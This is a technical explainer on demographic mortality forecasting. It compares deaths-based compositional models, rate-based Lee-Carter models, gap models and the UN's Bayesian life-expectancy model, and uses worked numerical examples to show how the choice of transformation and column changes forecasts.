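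With two years of data, one component fits the log-ratios exactly, and the result is the same as extending the logarithm of each share and dividing the resulting shares by their total of 1.086. With decades of data and more than a hundred ages, all the shares have to follow a single index, and the fit is no longer exact. For women in 15 Western European countries from 1960 to 2011, Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues found that one component captured more than 80 percent of the variation in 13 countries. The figure ranged from 66 percent in Norway to 98 percent in Germany. The fit for Spanish women was poorer at ages 15 and 30 than at older ages, but so few women die at 15 or 30 that the errors hardly affect life expectancy. Shang and Haberman chose the number of components from the data, and needed one for Australian women and two for Australian men.

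### Where the avoided deaths go

In the example, the share dying before 60 falls by 0.077 and the share dying between 60 and 79 falls by 0.049. The share dying at 80 or over rises by the sum of the two, 0.126. Ages with a negative b(x) lose deaths over time, in relative terms, and ages with a positive b(x) gain them. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues describe this shift as a lifesaving process, in which preventing a death at one age leads to an extra death at a later age. This link between ages is the main theoretical argument for deaths-based models, because in a model of death rates the rate at 60 can fall without affecting the rate at 85.

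The argument is weaker than it first appears. A Lee-Carter forecast also ends in a life table whose deaths sum to one, and the example in the previous section moved deaths to older ages in nearly the same proportions. Also, if the share dying at 50 falls, rescaling divides by a smaller total and raises the share dying at 20 as well as the share dying at 85, although someone who avoids death at 50 cannot die at 20 instead. Deaths move to older ages in the forecast because they did so in the fitting period, and b(x) carries that pattern forward.

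The fixed total has a clearer benefit when deaths are forecast by cause. Rate-based forecasts made cause by cause tend to be pessimistic, because causes that are rising or slowly declining come to dominate total mortality. Oeppen treated each combination of age and cause as a share of the same total, so deaths from one cause can rise only if deaths from others fall. In his Japanese data, the forecast by age and cause was no more pessimistic than the forecast by age alone.

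A disadvantage of CoDa is that its parameters are harder to interpret as risks. In Lee-Carter, b(x) shows how fast the death rate at an age falls, whereas in CoDa it shows how the share of deaths at that age changes relative to the shares at other ages. In the example, the log-ratio for ages 60 to 79 barely changes, yet the probability of dying between those ages falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and then to 0.40. Many more people reach 60, so the same share of births dying between 60 and 79 implies a much lower risk for each of them. To judge whether a forecast is medically plausible, the forecaster has to convert it into death rates, whose yearly improvement changes over time even when k(t) follows a straight line.

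Girosi and King's objection to Lee-Carter, that the age profile becomes more jagged as the forecast extends, also applies to CoDa. The log ratio of the shares of deaths at ages x and y changes each year by [b(x) − b(y)] times the drift, so unless the two b values are equal, the ratio grows or shrinks without limit. Basellini and Camarda's forecast death rates for Sweden and Switzerland in 2050 are jagged under both models.

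### Coherent forecasts of deaths

To keep CoDa forecasts for neighbouring countries from drifting apart, Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues adapt Li and Lee's coherent model to life-table deaths. They average the death rates of the 15 countries, giving Ireland the same weight as Germany, build a life table from the averages, and apply Oeppen's method to obtain a common age pattern B(x) and a common index K(t). For each country i they then divide the life-table deaths by the country's own average pattern and by the common factor, take log-ratios, and extract one more component from what remains. The full model is

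d(x,t,i) = a(x,i) × exp[B(x) × K(t)] × exp[b(x,i) × k(t,i)], rescaled to sum to one over ages

where the error term is left out. The common index follows a trend with drift. In the forecast of a country's own index, each yearly change is a fixed fraction of the one before, so the index levels off. If the fraction is one half and the index has just risen by 1, it will rise by another 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, and settle 1 above its present value.

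In 2011 the gap between the highest and lowest female life expectancies in the 15 countries was 3.3 years. By 2050 it widens to 5.7 years in separate CoDa forecasts and narrows to 2.8 years in the coherent forecast. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues note that the gap had stayed around 3.6 years since the 1980s, so even the coherent forecast differs slightly from recent experience.

The model can still fail for a country that has been moving away from the group for a long time, because its index may not level off. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues suggest leaving such countries out of the group. A country can also change direction after the forecast begins. Dutch women, for example, fell below the average, although the model had forecast that they would stay above it.

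### Zero deaths and the last age

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a single age with no deaths stops the calculation. In a small country, no ten-year-old girl may die in a given year. Rounding also produces zeros at the highest ages in published tables that start from 100,000 births. Shang and Haberman remove the rounding zeros by recalculating the deaths to six decimal places from the probabilities of dying.

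Zero has no logarithm, so zero death counts need a substitute value. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues replace each zero below age 80 with half the smallest positive count in the data and shrink the other counts slightly to keep the year's total unchanged. The choice of substitute is arbitrary but can greatly affect the logarithm. Using half a death instead of a twentieth of a death raises it by 2.3, as much as a tenfold increase in the share would. As in Lee-Carter, the decomposition gives that age as much weight as age 85. Shang and Haberman (2024), in *Forecasting age distribution of life-table death counts via α-transformation*, call such substitutions ad hoc and cite a comparison of four methods in which the conclusions depended strongly on the method.

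The table's final row also starts at age 110, and a forecast that keeps moving deaths to later ages cannot move them past it. The deaths pile up just below this limit, so ages at death look more tightly bunched than the trend implies. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues therefore extend the tables to age 120 by fitting a smooth curve to death rates from age 80 upwards, which also removes the zeros at these ages. The extension postpones the pile-up but makes the forecast depend on death rates between ages 110 and 120 that come from the curve, not from records.

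### Alternatives to the log-ratio

Since 2024 several papers have replaced the centred log-ratio with a transformation that tolerates zeros. Shang and Haberman's 2024 paper uses the α-transformation, which raises each share to a power α between 0 and 1. With D ages,

u(x) = d(x)^α / sum over ages of d(x)^α

z(x) = [D × u(x) − 1] / α

The z(x) values sum to zero, so one of them is redundant, and a matrix multiplication reduces the D values to D − 1 before the decomposition. As α approaches 0, z(x) approaches the centred log-ratio. At α = 1, z(x) is a linear function of the raw share, and the method ignores the compositional constraint. If the three shares are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, z for the first is −0.462 at α = 0, −0.433 at α = 0.5 and −0.400 at α = 1. A share of zero becomes −1/α, which is finite for any positive α.

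The forecaster reverses the transformation by calculating [α × z(x) + 1]^(1/α) and rescaling the results to sum to one. This fails if a forecast z(x) falls below −1/α, because the term in brackets is then negative. At α = 1, this is the same problem as the negative share that straight-line extrapolation produced at the start of this section. A larger α therefore makes zeros less extreme after the transformation but gives less protection against impossible forecasts.

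The forecaster chooses α by setting aside some years as a validation set, trying different values and keeping the one with the smallest forecast error. Using Australian data from 1921 to 2020, Shang and Haberman chose 0.35 for women and 0.05 for men. A zero share becomes about −2.8 when α is 0.35 but about −19 when α is 0.05, which is still an extreme value that can distort the decomposition.

Lim, Pathmanathan and Dabo-Niang (2026), in *Compositional data analysis for modelling and forecasting mortality using the α-transformation*, tuned α separately for 31 European populations. The best values for women ranged from 0 in five populations, including Spain and Poland, to 0.99 in Belgium. The neighbouring Netherlands had a value of 0.10. This large difference suggests that α partly reflects noise in a short validation period, since they tuned it on forecasts of only four years at a time. The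 α-transformation's forecast errors were similar to those of the log-ratio overall and smaller above age 90. The model needed an average of seven components for women and four for men to capture 80 percent of the variation, which makes it much harder to interpret than Oeppen's single index.

Another alternative adds up the deaths before transforming them. Shang and Haberman (2025), in *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries*, calculate the share of births who have died by the end of each age, F(x,t), and take the logarithm of the odds:

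Z(x,t) = ln[ F(x,t) / (1 − F(x,t)) ]

They decompose and forecast Z, convert it back to F, and subtract each value from the next to recover the deaths at each age. A year without deaths at age 10 causes no difficulty because deaths at younger ages keep the running total positive. Since 1 − F(x,t) is the share still alive at the next age, the method in effect forecasts the survivors column of the life table. Shang and Haberman report smaller errors than with the centred log-ratio across 24 countries. However, the formula for converting Z back does not force the forecast running total to rise with age, and any dip would mean a negative number of deaths.

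### Shifting and stretching a standard curve

Ugofilippo Basellini and Carlo Giovanni Camarda's segmented transformation model, published in 2019, forecasts the distribution of deaths at adult ages. It starts from one standard curve of deaths by age and describes each year's curve by how far the standard has to move along the age axis and how much it has to stretch or shrink on either side of its peak. The peak is at the modal age at death, the most common age at which adults die.

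If M_f is the modal age of the standard curve f and M_g is the modal age in the year in question, the shift is s = M_g − M_f. The model links the year's curve g to the standard through a transformed age t(x):

g(x) = f(t(x))

t(x) = M_f + b_L × (x − M_g) for ages up to M_g

t(x) = M_f + b_U × (x − M_g) for ages above M_g

Suppose the standard peaks at 85, the year's curve peaks at 88, b_L is 1.1 and b_U is 0.9. Age 78 is 10 years below the peak, so its transformed age is 85 − 1.1 × 10 = 74, and the curve at 78 is as high as the standard at 74. Age 98 is 10 years above the peak, so its transformed age is 85 + 0.9 × 10 = 94. A value above 1 squeezes deaths closer to the peak, and a value below 1 spreads them out. If both values are 1, the whole curve moves three years to the right without changing shape. Squeezing or stretching the curve changes the area under it, so it must be rescaled before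 it can serve as a life table.

To build the standard, Basellini and Camarda slide the curves of all the observed years along the age axis until their peaks coincide, then average them. Without this alignment, the average would be flatter and wider than any single year's curve. They calculate the shift directly from the modal ages and choose the b_L and b_U that make the recorded deaths most likely. They forecast the shift with its own time-series model and the two spread parameters with a joint model, in which each depends on the previous year's values of both.

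These parameters are easier to judge than those of CoDa. If the distribution shifts by one year and its spread stays the same, the whole curve moves up by one year of age, and a forecaster can compare that pace with the past. The model also doesn't take logarithms of individual shares, so ages without deaths need no substitute values. But every forecast is a shifted and stretched copy of the average past shape, so the model cannot produce a new feature, such as a second peak at very high ages.

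Three parameters cannot describe infant deaths or the bump in mortality among young adults, so the 2020 version splits mortality into childhood, early-adult and old-age components. The old-age component keeps the segmented transformation. Childhood deaths always peak at age 0 and need only one spread parameter, and early-adult deaths need a shift and one spread parameter. The forecaster must also predict each component's share of all deaths. The three shares must sum to one, so Basellini and Camarda return to compositional methods and forecast the logarithms of the ratios of two shares to the third. In their forecasts for Sweden and Switzerland, death rates are smooth over age.

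## Models that extrapolate life expectancy itself

A direct model extrapolates life expectancy without first forecasting death rates or deaths by age. The simplest version fits a straight line to a country's past life expectancies and extends it. If life expectancy rose from 70 to 80 years over the last 50 years, the line adds 0.2 years every year and reaches 84 after another 20. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues found that such lines give higher forecasts than models of death rates. They note that life expectancy has no upper limit in theory, so the method sets no ceiling on the forecast. The evidence for the method is that life expectancy in rich countries has risen along nearly straight lines for decades, and the world record has done so since 1840.

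### Best-practice life expectancy

Best-practice life expectancy is the highest that any country reaches in a given year. In 2002 Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel traced it for women from 1840 to 2000. It rose steadily, by about three months a year, from about 45 years in Sweden to about 85 in Japan. In a paper published the same year, Kevin White found a similarly steady rise for both men and women in 21 industrial countries between 1955 and 1995, according to Hum, Verguet and colleagues (2015) in *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy … Slowing?* The trend was closest to linear for the average of all 21 countries.

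The record for life expectancy passes from one country to another, so it can keep rising at the same pace even if each leading country eventually slows down. Because the record is a maximum, adding a country to the data can raise it but never lower it. Few countries had reliable death records in 1840, so the true record in the early years may have been higher than the line shows, and the true slope a little flatter.

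### Forecasting the gap to the leader

A line for the record does not by itself give a forecast for any particular country. In 2012 Tiziana Torri and Vaupel proposed forecasting the record first and then the country's distance from it:

country's life expectancy = best-practice life expectancy − gap

They let the gap change by random percentages instead of random amounts, so it can shrink towards zero but never turn negative. In 2018 Marius Pascariu, Vladimir Canudas-Romo and Vaupel extended the idea to both sexes in the double-gap model. They subtract a country's gap from the female record to get its female life expectancy, then subtract the gap between the sexes to get male life expectancy.

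Suppose the record female life expectancy is 87 years and rises by 0.25 years a year. A country's women are 4 years behind the record, and this gap shrinks by 1 percent a year. After 30 years the record is 94.5, the gap is 3.0 and the country's female life expectancy is 91.5. If male life expectancy is then 4 years lower than female, it is 87.5.

Countries in a gap model share one trend, much as they do in a coherent rate-based forecast, and the model does not project a decade of stagnation in one country indefinitely. However, any error in the record line affects every country's forecast. If the record in the example rose by only 0.125 years a year, forecast life expectancy for the country's women would be 87.8 years instead of 91.5.

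### The United Nations model

The United Nations projects life expectancy for 237 countries and areas, many of which lack the data for a rate-based model. Lee-Carter and its variants need death rates by age for at least three decades, according to *Mortality and life expectancy forecast for (comparatively) high mortality countries*. Adrian Raftery, a statistician at the University of Washington, and colleagues developed a model that needs only past life expectancies. Each year's value is the previous year's plus a gain that depends on the level already reached:

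e(t+1) = e(t) + g(e(t)) + random error

Here e(t) is female life expectancy at birth in year t, and g is the expected gain. The methodology report for the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) explains why the gain should first rise and then fall. Life expectancy grows slowly while hygiene and nutrition begin to improve, then faster once vaccination, clean water and basic medical care save large numbers of children. Growth later slows because most remaining deaths are from chronic diseases at older ages, which are harder to prevent, and each death avoided adds fewer years.

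Raftery and colleagues describe this rise and fall with two S-shaped curves, one added and one subtracted:

g(e) = k / (1 + exp[−4.4 × (e − c1) / w1]) − (k − z) / (1 + exp[−4.4 × (e − c2) / w2])

The first curve raises the yearly gain towards k as life expectancy increases through a range w1 years wide, centred on c1. The second lowers it towards z over a range w2 years wide, centred on c2. The constant 4.4 makes each curve complete the middle 80 percent of its change within its range. For example, k might be 0.55, z 0.125, the centres 33.5 and 75, and the widths 41 and 22, which are close to the UN's default settings when expressed as yearly gains.

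| Life expectancy | Expected gain per year |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 0.42 |
| 80 | 0.24 |
| 85 | 0.17 |
| 90 | 0.14 |

At these rates, a country's life expectancy takes about 25 years to rise from 80 to 85 and another 32 to reach 90. If it rose steadily by three months a year, each five-year gain would take 20 years.

The UN estimates each country's curve from both that country's history and other countries' data. It uses a Bayesian hierarchical model, which treats each country's parameters as draws from a worldwide distribution and estimates that distribution from all the countries together. A country where life expectancy is 62 has no data of its own on how fast it will improve at 80, so the model uses the worldwide pattern to estimate this. The UN fits the model to data from 1950 onwards, excluding the pandemic years, and simulates 10,000 future paths for each country.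 The mean of the paths is the published projection for women, and their spread gives the prediction intervals.

The data provide little information about the long-run gain z, because the highest female life expectancy so far is about 86. The UN therefore caps z at a level that makes the typical long-run gain about 0.125 years a year, half the slope of Oeppen and Vaupel's line. This is about how fast the maximum age at death among women has risen in countries such as Sweden and Norway since around 1970. The UN reasons that the average length of life cannot rise faster than the maximum forever. This is true, but it only weakly constrains forecasts for this century. If the average is 86 and the oldest women die at 110, an average that rises by 0.125 years a year faster than the maximum needs almost two centuries to catch up.

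The UN also adjusts the model where its results look implausible. In the 2024 revision, staff judged the projections too high for 56 countries and areas, including Brazil and Nigeria, and too low for 24, including Japan and the Netherlands. They changed the allowed parameter values for all 80, drawing on the experience of the leading countries in each region. In a 2017 technical paper on the model's sensitivity to its starting assumptions, the UN found that such settings matter most where life expectancy is low. For 60 countries that have had substantial HIV epidemics, the UN uses a version of the model that includes HIV prevalence and treatment.

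A second model forecasts the gap between female and male life expectancy and subtracts it from the female projection to get the male one. Raftery, Lalic and Gerland found that the gap has tended to widen while female life expectancy is below 75 and to narrow above it. The UN projects that the gap will keep narrowing until female life expectancy reaches 86 and then stay constant apart from random variation. Raftery and colleagues projected smaller gaps than the UN previously had for most countries, and therefore longer lives for men.

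### Recovering death rates by age

Many life tables have the same projected life expectancy, so the UN has to choose one for its population projections. It uses one of three methods, depending on the data.

For 25 countries with good records, including Japan, France and the United States, the UN uses the Lee-Carter model with the rotating age pattern that Li and colleagues proposed. It sets the time index each year to the value that reproduces the projected life expectancy, rather than extrapolating the index. In the three-row Lee-Carter example, a fall of 1 in the index raised life expectancy from 72.6 to 77.8 years. A projected life expectancy of 77.8 therefore implies a fall of 1, which determines the death rates.

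For 204 countries and areas, the UN starts from a recent age pattern of mortality and applies the improvements by age that are typical at each level of life expectancy in the Human Mortality Database. It gradually blends the result into a model life table, a standard age pattern built from many populations. The typical improvements are observed only up to a life expectancy of about 80 to 85 for women and 75 to 80 for men, and the UN extrapolates them beyond that. For the other eight areas, which are very small or poorly documented, it uses a model life table alone.

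Clark (2026), in *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space*, criticises the two-step approach because it compresses the age pattern into one number and then has to rebuild it. Clark tested a reconstruction of the UN's method against a model that forecasts all ages together. The reconstruction's death rates by age were less accurate, even at short horizons where its life expectancy forecasts were better. The criticism applies less to the 25 countries with good records, because there the UN takes both the starting pattern and the historical pace of change at each age from the country's own data. Insurers need death rates rather than an average, so rebuilding the age pattern can matter as much to them as forecasting life expectancy.

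### The UN's latest projections

The UN Population Division still presented the 2024 revision, its twenty-eighth, as the current edition in October 2026. The revision puts global life expectancy at 73.3 years in 2024 and projects 77.4 in 2054. The Division estimates that global life expectancy fell from 72.6 in 2019 to 70.9 during the pandemic, and that life expectancy has since recovered in nearly all countries. The global figure rose by 8.4 years between 1995 and 2024, or 0.29 a year, about twice the projected rate of 0.14. The UN expects more than half of all deaths to occur at age 80 or over by the late 2050s, compared with 17 percent in 1995.

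Even the present level of life expectancy is uncertain. The World Health Organization estimates that global life expectancy was 73.4 years in 2019 and 73.3 in 2023, as Global Issues reported in *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). The WHO and UN estimates for 2019 differ by 0.8 years, about as much as the UN projects life expectancy to rise in six years.

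### Whether the line can continue

Gap models extend the record line at its historical slope, and the UN assumes a long-run pace half as steep. Oeppen and Vaupel defended the line by citing proposed limits that had already been exceeded. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin put the limit of life expectancy at 64.75 years, which women in New Zealand had already passed. In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that life expectancy at birth was highly unlikely to exceed 85. Women in the leading countries have since passed that age, though the figure for both sexes together is lower. Vaupel also argued that gains in the leading countries would shrink if they were approaching a limit, and the record showed no slowdown up to 2000. In 2009 Vaupel and colleagues concluded that if the historical pace continued, most babies born since 2000 in long-lived countries would reach 100.

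Jacques Vallin and France Meslé objected that the single line is really a series of segments with different causes. Until the 1960s, vaccines, antiseptics and antibiotics cut deaths from infections, mainly among children. Later gains came from fewer adult deaths from heart disease, as smoking declined and treatment improved. On this reading, the line stayed straight because a new source of progress arrived as the old one ran out, and another may not follow. The UN cites their work when it states that record life expectancy has risen more slowly since the leading countries passed 75 in the 1960s.

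Olshansky's argument for limits rests on the arithmetic of the life table. In the three-row table from the first section, preventing every death before age 60 would raise life expectancy from 72.6 to 79.5 years, but that gain can be made only once. Further gains must come from preventing deaths at older ages, where each death prevented adds fewer years. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*, a review of American data, reports that life expectancy at birth rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, but that gains after age 65 were slow and probably slowing.

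In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues tested the argument using 1990–2019 data from the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. They found that improvements in life expectancy had slowed overall since 1990, and concluded that no more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to survive to 100 unless medicine can markedly slow biological ageing. This contradicts Vaupel's 2009 forecast for people born in 2000, which cannot be checked for many decades. But the slowdown has already been observed, and *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025) also finds signs of it for generations still alive.

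Life expectancy can, however, rise more slowly without approaching a limit, as it does in the UN's model. Hum and colleagues, who studied 166 countries from 1950 to 2010, found that the average yearly gain in life expectancy fell from 5.9 to 4.0 months and that gains in child and adult survival also slowed. But the probability of surviving from 60 to 80 improved faster over time, most clearly in high-income countries, where the slowdown in life expectancy was too small to distinguish from chance. These data end before the 2010s, so they don't address Olshansky's evidence for that decade, but they are evidence against a fixed barrier at older ages.

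The dispute is therefore largely about how fast death rates can fall among older adults. Beyond about age 40, the death rate rises by roughly 10 percent with each year of age, so cutting it by about 10 percent at all these ages postpones deaths by about a year. Where few people die young, raising life expectancy by three months a year requires adult death rates to fall by about 2.4 percent a year, while the UN's long-run pace requires about 1.2 percent. The slowdown since 1990 makes the faster rate a doubtful default assumption for the leading countries, but does not rule out the slower one.

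## Why the same past gives different futures

Most of the models described so far extend a past trend in a straight line, but each applies the line to a different quantity, and a trend that is straight in one quantity is generally curved in the others. Forecasts based on exactly the same past therefore start to diverge in the first year, and the gap widens the further ahead they go.

### Three forecasts from two life tables

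The three-row life table from the first section serves as year 0. It gives a probability of dying of 0.20 before age 60 and 0.50 between 60 and 79, and a life expectancy of 72.6 years. If the two probabilities fall to 0.15 and 0.40 by year 20, 0.85 of births reach 60, 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34 die between 60 and 79, and the other 0.51 die at 80 or over. If the average ages at death within the groups stay at 45, 71 and 88, life expectancy in year 20 is 0.15 × 45 + 0.34 × 71 + 0.51 × 88 = 75.8 years.

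Three forecasters have only these two life tables and want to forecast life expectancy in years 40 and 60. The first extends the logarithms of the probabilities of dying in a straight line, much as a rate-based model would. This multiplies each probability by the same factor in every period, here 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 for the youngest group and 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 for the middle group. The probabilities are then 0.1125 and 0.32 in year 40, and 0.084 and 0.256 in year 60.

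Another approach extends the log-ratios of the life-table deaths, as Oeppen's method does. Between years 0 and 20, the three shares changed by factors of 0.75, 0.85 and 1.275. Applying these factors once to the year-20 shares gives 0.1125, 0.289 and 0.650, and dividing each by their sum, 1.052, gives the forecast for year 40. Applying the factors twice gives values that sum to 1.159, and dividing by that sum gives the forecast for year 60.

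The remaining forecaster extends life expectancy itself, which rose by 3.17 years in 20 years, and adds 3.17 for each further period.

| What the forecaster extends | Year | Share dying under 60 | Share dying at 60 to 79 | Share dying at 80 or over | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of dying | 40 | 0.113 | 0.284 | 0.604 | 78.3 |
| Log probabilities of dying | 60 | 0.084 | 0.234 | 0.681 | 80.4 |
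| Log-ratios of deaths | 40 | 0.107 | 0.275 | 0.618 | 78.7 |
| Log-ratios of deaths | 60 | 0.073 | 0.212 | 0.715 | 81.3 |
| Life expectancy | 40 | – | – | – | 78.9 |
| Life expectancy | 60 | – | – | – | 82.1 |

All three forecasts match years 0 and 20 exactly, but they differ by 0.6 years in year 40 and by 1.7 years in year 60.

The forecasts that work through the life table can never exceed 88 years, because the average age at death in the oldest group is fixed at 88. The straight-line forecast of life expectancy passes 88 just before year 100. Real models have a similar ceiling at the last age of the table, usually 110, but Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues found that its effect was negligible over a 25-year forecast.

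### Why constant improvement brings smaller gains

In the forecast from log probabilities, mortality falls at a constant percentage rate, but life expectancy gains 3.2 years in the first 20 years, 2.6 in the next 20 and 2.1 in the last 20. The gains shrink because the same percentage cut prevents fewer early deaths when mortality is lower. A 25 percent cut prevents 5 early deaths per 100 births when the probability of early death is 0.20, 3.75 when it is 0.15, and 2.8 when it is 0.1125.

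A general formula for this effect comes from Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2003), in *Decomposing Change in Life Expectancy*. If the death rate at some age falls by 2 percent, 2 percent of the deaths at that age do not happen, and each person saved lives on for the average remaining lifetime at that age. Adding this up over all ages gives the yearly gain:

gain in life expectancy = sum over ages of ρ(x) × d(x) × e(x)

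Here ρ(x) is the rate of mortality improvement at age x, d(x) is the share of deaths at that age and e(x) is remaining life expectancy. The sum is the average of the product of ρ and e, with each age weighted by its deaths. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

gain in life expectancy = average ρ × years lost at death + covariance of ρ and e

The years lost at death are the average remaining life expectancy at the ages when people die. The covariance is positive when mortality improves fastest at the ages with the highest remaining life expectancy, usually the young ages. It is zero when mortality improves at the same pace at all ages.

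Vaupel and Canudas Romo applied the formula to Sweden:

| Year | Average improvement per year | Years lost at death | Product of the two | Covariance | Yearly gain in life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 1.85% | 22.4 | 0.414 | 0.044 | 0.458 |
| 1953 | 2.08% | 12.0 | 0.249 | 0.042 | 0.291 |
| 1998 | 1.59% | 10.1 | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.191 |

Mortality was falling faster in 1953 than in 1903, but the yearly gain in life expectancy was more than a third smaller because the years of life lost per death had almost halved. In 1903 more than half of the gain came from lower mortality among children under three, who had decades left to live if they survived. In 1998 nearly two-thirds came from people aged 60 to 89.

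The same thing happens in the three-row example. If a death at 80 or over counts as no loss, because the average age at death in that group is fixed, the years lost at death fall from 13.7 in year 0 to 7.2 in year 60 of the log-probability forecast. The yearly gain in life expectancy falls with them, from 0.18 to 0.09 years.

In real populations the years lost do not fall to zero. Vaupel and Canudas Romo show that if the death rate rises by a constant proportion b with each year of age, the years lost at death settle near 1/b. For Sweden in 2000, 1/b was 10.1 years, and the years lost by people dying after age 30 were 10.0. If death rates at every age fell by 1.6 percent a year from then on, life expectancy would rise almost linearly, by about 0.16 years a year.

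In a Lee-Carter forecast, gains in life expectancy usually keep slowing beyond that point because the model's fixed rates of mortality improvement are lower for the very old than for the young. As deaths move to ages with slower improvement, the death-weighted average ρ falls even though the rate at each age stays the same. The covariance also shrinks because few people still die at the ages where mortality improves fastest.

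The formula also shows that, as years lost fall, mortality must improve faster and faster to keep life expectancy rising in a straight line. If the covariance is ignored, a gain of three months a year now takes an improvement of about 2.4 percent a year, but took only 1.1 percent with Sweden's years lost of 1903. In the three-row example, if both probabilities of dying fall by the same percentage, they must fall by 23 percent in the first 20 years, 28 percent in the next 20 and 36 percent in the last 20. A direct model contains no death rates, so a forecaster who uses one can easily overlook this assumption.

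### What a straight line implies after each transformation

Forecasters usually transform a column before they extend it. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues worked out the rate of improvement (the proportional fall per year) implied by a straight line in each transformed quantity. In the formulas below, f is the quantity, t is time, A is a constant and c is the slope of the decline.

With the logarithm, the line is

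ln f = A − c × t

so the rate of improvement is c in every year, as in the Lee-Carter model.

With the log-odds, or logit, which suits a probability of dying, the line is

ln[ f / (1 − f) ] = A − c × t

Differentiating gives

rate of improvement = c × (1 − f)

As the probability of dying, f, falls, 1 − f approaches 1 and the rate of improvement approaches its maximum, c. The rate is half of c where half of the people die and 99 percent of c where 1 in 100 die. The two transformations therefore give almost the same forecast at most single years of age and differ noticeably only among the very old, where a large share die each year. This is why Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues found that forecasts from log death rates and from the log-odds of dying hardly differ.

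For the centred log-ratio of life-table deaths, each age has its own slope c(x), and the shares must be rescaled to sum to one:

d(x,t) = exp[ A(x) − c(x) × t ] / S(t)

where S(t) is the sum of the exponentials over all ages. Differentiating gives

rate of improvement at age x = c(x) − C(t)

where C(t) is the average of the slopes over all ages, weighted by the deaths at each age in year t. At ages where the share of deaths grows, the slope is negative. As deaths accumulate at those ages, C(t) falls, and the rate of improvement rises at every age by the same amount. It can never slow down, because the weights always move towards the ages with the lowest slopes.

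Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues' conclusion that this rise has no limit depends on an approximation. They fit a quadratic curve in time to the logarithm of S(t), which explains more than 99 percent of its variation in all 18 of their countries, and then let time go to infinity. Under the exact formula the rise has a ceiling, because once nearly all deaths occur at the age with the lowest slope, C(t) equals that slope and stops falling. Their earlier forecast is consistent with this. In 2017 they used compositional data analysis to project the life-table deaths of French women to 2050, and found that the rates of improvement rose faster and faster until the mid-2030s and then more slowly. Over the few decades of a typical forecast the ceiling is still some way off, so improvement keeps accelerating under either formula.

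### Faster and faster falls in the probability of dying

Converting the forecast shares of deaths into probabilities of dying allows a direct comparison with the log-probability forecast:

| Age group and forecast | Year 0 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 60 | Fall in each 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, log probabilities | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 25%, 25%, 25% |
| Under 60, log-ratios of deaths | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.073 | 25%, 29%, 32% |
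| 60 to 79, log probabilities | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.256 | 20%, 20%, 20% |
| 60 to 79, log-ratios of deaths | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.229 | 20%, 23%, 26% |

Both forecasts start from the same observed falls in the probability of dying, 25 percent in the youngest group and 20 percent in the middle one. In the deaths-based forecast, the falls then grow with each 20-year period, approaching limits of 41 and 33 percent. The middle group's limit follows from its odds of dying, which are the ratio of deaths between 60 and 79 to deaths at 80 or over. This ratio was 1 in year 0 and two-thirds in year 20, and the model multiplies it by two-thirds in every later period. A small probability nearly equals its odds, so as the probability becomes small, it also falls by about a third each period.

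The acceleration comes entirely from the choice of what to hold steady. The two life tables cover only one interval, which can show how fast mortality fell but not whether the fall was getting faster. Because mortality falls faster in this forecast, the gains in life expectancy shrink less than in the log-probability forecast. They are 3.2, 3.0 and 2.5 years over the three periods, compared with 3.2, 2.6 and 2.1.

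### The column and the transformation

A deaths-based model differs from a rate-based one both in the column it extends and in the transformation it applies. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues treat these as separate causes of the gap between forecasts, and they demonstrate the effect of the column with a simple model of mortality. Suppose that the death rate rises exponentially with age and falls by the same proportion v each year at all ages:

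m(x,t) = α × exp(β × x) × exp(−v × t)

The survivors in the same life tables are then

l(x,t) = exp[ −(α/β) × (exp(β × x) − 1) × exp(−v × t) ]

The logarithm of the death rate follows a straight line over time, but the logarithm of the share surviving follows a curve that flattens as it approaches zero. Halving every death rate changes the share surviving to any given age to its square root. If half of all births survive to 80, three successive halvings raise that share to 71, 84 and then 92 percent. Extending the first increase as a straight line, in either the share surviving or its logarithm, would forecast far more survivors than the death rates imply.

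The three-row example allows a cleaner separation because a forecaster can apply the same transformation to different columns. The table gives life expectancy in year 60 for each combination of transformation and column.

| Column extended | No transformation | Logarithm | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of dying | 82.6 | 80.4 | 81.0 |
| Survivors | 82.1 | 84.0 | 81.1 |

With the logarithm, switching from the probabilities column of the life table to the survivors column adds 3.7 years to forecast life expectancy. With the log-odds, it adds only 0.1, partly because both columns give the same odds of dying before 60. Switching from the logarithm to the log-odds raises the forecast based on probabilities by 0.6 years and lowers the one based on survivors by 3.0. The effect of each choice therefore depends on the other.

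In practice, the choice of column limits the choice of transformation. If the linear trend in the logarithm of survivors is extended to year 80, 102 percent of births reach age 60, which is impossible. The untransformed columns also reach impossible values after year 80. The log-odds avoid both problems, although Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues point out that their survivors model does not force the forecast number of survivors to decline with age.

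Extrapolating the untransformed shares of deaths linearly gives 82.1 years, the same as the direct model. The forecasts match because life expectancy is a weighted sum of the shares when the average age at death within each group is fixed, so a linear trend in the shares gives a linear trend in life expectancy. Extrapolating the centred log-ratios of the same shares linearly gives 81.3 years. The column and data are the same, so the 0.8-year difference is due to the transformation alone.

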